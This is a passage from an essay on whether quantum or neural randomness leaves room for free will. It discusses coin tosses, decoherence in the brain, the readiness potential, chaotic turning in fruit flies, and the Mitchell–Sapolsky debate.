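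For real billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 cm that travel a metre between collisions, the uncertainty starts at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton. But each collision multiplies it by about 70, so after eight collisions it is as large as the radius of a ball, and quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball will be hit next. Albrecht and Phillips did the same calculation for other systems:

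| System | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | Fewer than 1 |
| Air | Fewer than 1 |

One paper concludes that all the randomness in water is quantum in origin. If so, the randomness in the ion channels that the water jostles, and in the timing of nerve signals, is quantum in origin too.

They then apply this to a coin toss. A hand moving upwards at 5 metres per second flips a coin, which leaves 5 metres per second faster than the hand. If the nerve signal for the flip comes a millisecond late, the coin's time in the air changes by half a millisecond. A similar error in the catch brings the total uncertainty to about 0.7 milliseconds. A coin one centimetre across, struck at its edge, would make nearly half a turn in that time, which is enough to swap heads and tails. This is consistent with Hoefer's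 report that coins flipped under precisely controlled conditions behave identically, because on this account the randomness comes from the person tossing the coin.

Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument, and their numbers favour the conclusion. Few real coins are as small as a centimetre across. For a coin of 2.4 cm, about the size of a US quarter, their formula gives an uncertainty of only about a fifth of a turn, so errors in timing alone wouldn't make the toss fair. Their case for water is stronger, because the quantum uncertainty is already large by the first collision. But it shows true randomness only if quantum chance is truly random. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, the exact positions of the water molecules would determine when each channel opened.

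### Short-lived superpositions

A well-known calculation seems to point the other way. A *superposition* is a quantum state that combines several possibilities, and a quantum computer works by making those possibilities interfere with one another. In *decoherence*, contact with the surroundings destroys this interference. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that superpositions in the brain could last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The processes that matter to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times as long. He concluded that we should think of the brain as a classical system, not as a quantum computer.

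Tegmark was arguing against a proposal by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that superpositions in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, play a part in consciousness. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff and two colleagues replied that he had analysed the wrong kind of superposition. But as *Quantum Models of Mind* points out, they accepted his figure of 10⁻²⁰ seconds for how long a neuron can be both firing and not firing.

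Albrecht and Phillips can accept Tegmark's result too, because their argument needs a random outcome, not a lasting superposition. A Geiger counter, for example, is large and warm, so any superposition of "clicked" and "not clicked" decoheres almost at once, yet the time of the click is as random as the decay that caused it. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review, describes superpositions in the brain as decaying to "mere mixtures". In a mixture, each possibility keeps its probability but no longer interferes with the others. Tegmark's result is therefore evidence against quantum computing in the brain, but not against quantum chance there.

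### When noise cancels out

True randomness in single molecules might still never affect a choice. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that so many quantum events occur in the brain at any time that they cancel one another out.

How much noise cancels depends on how evenly balanced the options are. Suppose 101 cells each "vote" for one of two actions, independently, and the majority wins:

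| Probability that each cell votes for action A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.51 | about 58% |
| 0.6 | about 98% |
| 0.7 | more than 99.99% |

When the cells favour A even moderately, their noise hardly ever changes the result. When they are evenly split, noise decides everything. If brains work at all like this, chance will have most influence in torn decisions, which is where Balaguer wants it, and in choices that nobody cares about. (Real neurons share some of their noise, so it cancels less completely than in this example.)

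Even then, it would be hard to trace the decision to any single event. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes work written with Mitchell, finds little evidence that one quantum event can generally sway a neuron, or that one extra impulse from one neuron can generally sway a mammal's decision. Potter thinks that chance inside the brain comes from many small events whose combined effects grow because the brain's activity is chaotic. Single quantum events do sometimes have large effects, as when cosmic rays corrupt a computer's memory or damage DNA and cause cancer, but those rays come from outside the brain.

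### When to press a button

Some experiments bear more directly on how noise affects action. When people move a finger whenever they feel like it, electrical activity over the brain's motor areas builds up gradually beforehand. This build-up, the *readiness potential*, can begin two seconds or more before people report deciding to move, according to Technology Networks' *How the brain initiates spontaneous actions*. Many people took it as a sign that the brain had already decided unconsciously.

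Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a different explanation. They modelled a task in which people have to move at some point in the next several seconds but get no cue about when. In their model, a level of activity *x* rises with a steady input, leaks away in proportion to its size, and fluctuates at random. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. Over a short time d*t*, the change in *x* is

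(*I* − *kx*) d*t* + noise,

where *I* is the input and *k* is the rate of leakage.

Suppose *I* is 0.1 per second, *k* is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would level off at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the person would never move. If noise makes *x* wander around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will eventually cross the threshold, and the noise largely determines when.

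The gradual build-up then comes from how researchers average their recordings. They line up many trials by the moment of movement, so every trial ends with *x* at the threshold. Similarly, if we ran the coin counter many times, stopped each run when it first reached +10, and lined up the runs by their last tick, the average would climb towards +10 even though every toss was fair.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model in a second experiment by interrupting people at unpredictable moments with a signal to respond at once. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest when it already happens to be high. The recordings before the fastest responses did show a slow change in voltage that began well before the interruption, although nobody could have been preparing for it. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, a review, adds that on this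 model the decision comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they made it.

Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that real neural noise at one moment resembles the noise just before it, unlike a series of coin tosses, and explores how the accumulator model behaves with such noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others only when told to. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before the freely timed skips than before the instructed ones. The model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased before a free action, which suggests that something in the brain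 may regulate the noise.

None of this shows that the noise is truly random. Researchers usually simulate such models with pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic, so a deterministic process can produce everything the model predicts. The task also gives people no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so it is more like picking a soup can than making the decision Kane's businesswoman faces.

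### Flies in a white drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, looked for structure in behaviour that seems random. They glued fruit flies to copper hooks and suspended them inside a drum, where each fly flew in place for 30 minutes while a sensor recorded every attempt to turn left or right. The flies were in three groups of 13. One group saw only a blank white wall. The other two could steer their surroundings by trying to turn. One of these groups saw a single black stripe on the wall, and the other saw an even pattern of dashes.

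The flies in the blank drum kept turning, although nothing around them changed. If simple noise had triggered the turns at a constant average rate, the gaps between turns would have followed a known pattern. None of the three groups fit that pattern, and there were too many long gaps. A more complex model in which the rate itself varied at random could produce the long gaps, but not the order of the gaps. Shuffling each fly's gaps rarely preserved the structure of the original sequence. A mathematical model that allowed small differences to grow also predicted the flies' turning better than a simpler one did.

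Maye and colleagues conclude that noise can't be the only source of the variation, and that unstable, chaotic circuits in the fly's brain generate much of it. They call the resulting behaviour "indeterministic", meaning that nobody could predict it exactly, but stress that the processes behind it "may very well be deterministic". If the processes are deterministic, a replay from the same state would produce exactly the same turns. If a little true randomness enters as well, an unstable circuit would magnify it. As we'd expect from Werndl's results, we can't tell from the recordings which of these is happening.

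The study does suggest that unpredictability is useful because it makes an animal harder to catch. A female house fly that turned in a predictable way would be easy for a pursuing male to intercept. Evolution could therefore favour brains that vary their behaviour and control how much they vary it. But chaos would work as well as chance, because the male can't measure the state of the female's brain.

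### Room for the organism to decide

Mitchell and Potter think that even if no single random event decides anything, indeterminism leaves the outcome open for the organism itself to settle. They argue for this with the physicist George Ellis in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025). They complain that philosophers usually imagine a deterministic brain that random events occasionally interrupt. Much like Gisin and Del Santo, they propose instead that every physical state is slightly indefinite, so the future of a chaotic system like the brain is *always* open to some degree. The interesting question is then where control comes from, rather than where freedom does.

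Their case against determinism is too quick. They think Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means the world can't be in an exact state. But in Bohmian mechanics the world is always in an exact state, and measurements still obey the principle.

If they are right about indefiniteness, though, the laws governing particles leave some "causal slack", Potter argues, and the organisation of a living thing can determine what happens within it. On this account, living things last only because they keep narrowing what their parts might do, and nervous systems evolved to do this on the basis of reasons. When Jane deliberates about what to tell John, she works out how much honesty and comfort matter in this situation, rather than consulting weights already stored in her brain. Her brain as a whole then settles into a decision through a noisy process that she controls.

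The philosopher Philip Goff objects that physics leaves less room for free choice than this. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff imagines deciding whether to water a dragon tree when quantum mechanics gives a 90 per cent chance that the particles in his body will move as they would if he watered it. He argues that if physics fixes those odds, it constrains him no less than if it fixed the act.

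Potter answers that decisions have no definite probabilities beforehand, because people meet endless new situations and no brain could store the odds of every response to every one of them. That conclusion doesn't follow. A chess program stores no reply to a position that has never occurred before, but its code and current state still determine its move. In the same way, Jane's brain and the laws of nature could give her a 0.6 probability of speaking without her brain storing that number.

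### Sapolsky and Clark

Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, replies to Mitchell that neither quantum events nor noisy neurons can give us free will. He thinks neural noise is less random than it looks, because the nervous system regulates when it occurs. He suggests that finding free will in this noise is like finding it in a drama student who improvises within limits set by the teacher. Even if the noise were completely random, he argues, a moral compass that depended on randomness would be no better than one that depended on our ignorance.

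Sapolsky's main argument, like Strawson's, is that people didn't choose to become who they are, and it isn't about noise. He traces what people want to genes, hormones, childhood and culture. He accepts that the future was not settled at the Big Bang, but he gives the wrong reason, which is that complicated systems are chaotic. Chaos makes the future unpredictable, but it doesn't stop the future from being settled in advance.

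Mitchell answers that all these influences can shape a decision without settling it. Laws and past cases guide a judge, for example, but the judge still has to weigh them in each new case. He also finds Sapolsky's argument circular, because Sapolsky reasons that people don't choose freely now since they never chose freely before. Sapolsky replies that it is equally circular to say that people choose freely now because they earlier chose to become who they are. He adds that animals deal with new situations by sorting them into categories, and that nobody chooses the categories they start with.

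Sapolsky seems right that randomness can't give anyone control, but Mitchell and Potter agree with him. They think control comes from how the organism is organised, and that indeterminism only leaves room for it.

On their account, an organism controls what it does by constraining the randomness in its parts. Clark (2025) argues in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* that this randomness therefore can't make a choice more the organism's own, or make anyone more responsible for it than they would be under determinism. He also asks why anyone would want the power to act against everything that their character, desires and deliberation favour. He goes too far in assuming that controlling a choice means making it inevitable, since a surgeon whose hand very occasionally fails at random still controls her scalpel. But his main point doesn't need that assumption, because she exercises control when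 her hand succeeds, and the random failures don't add to it.

Potter would presumably reply that in a deterministic world the laws governing particles would determine everything, leaving nothing for the organism to do. But one of his own examples counts against this. He illustrates how organisation can constrain matter with a computer, whose hardware and software channel the flow of electrons. They would channel it just as well if the electrons moved deterministically. A thermostat in a deterministic world would still control a room's temperature, and a deterministic Jane would still weigh her reasons and act on them.
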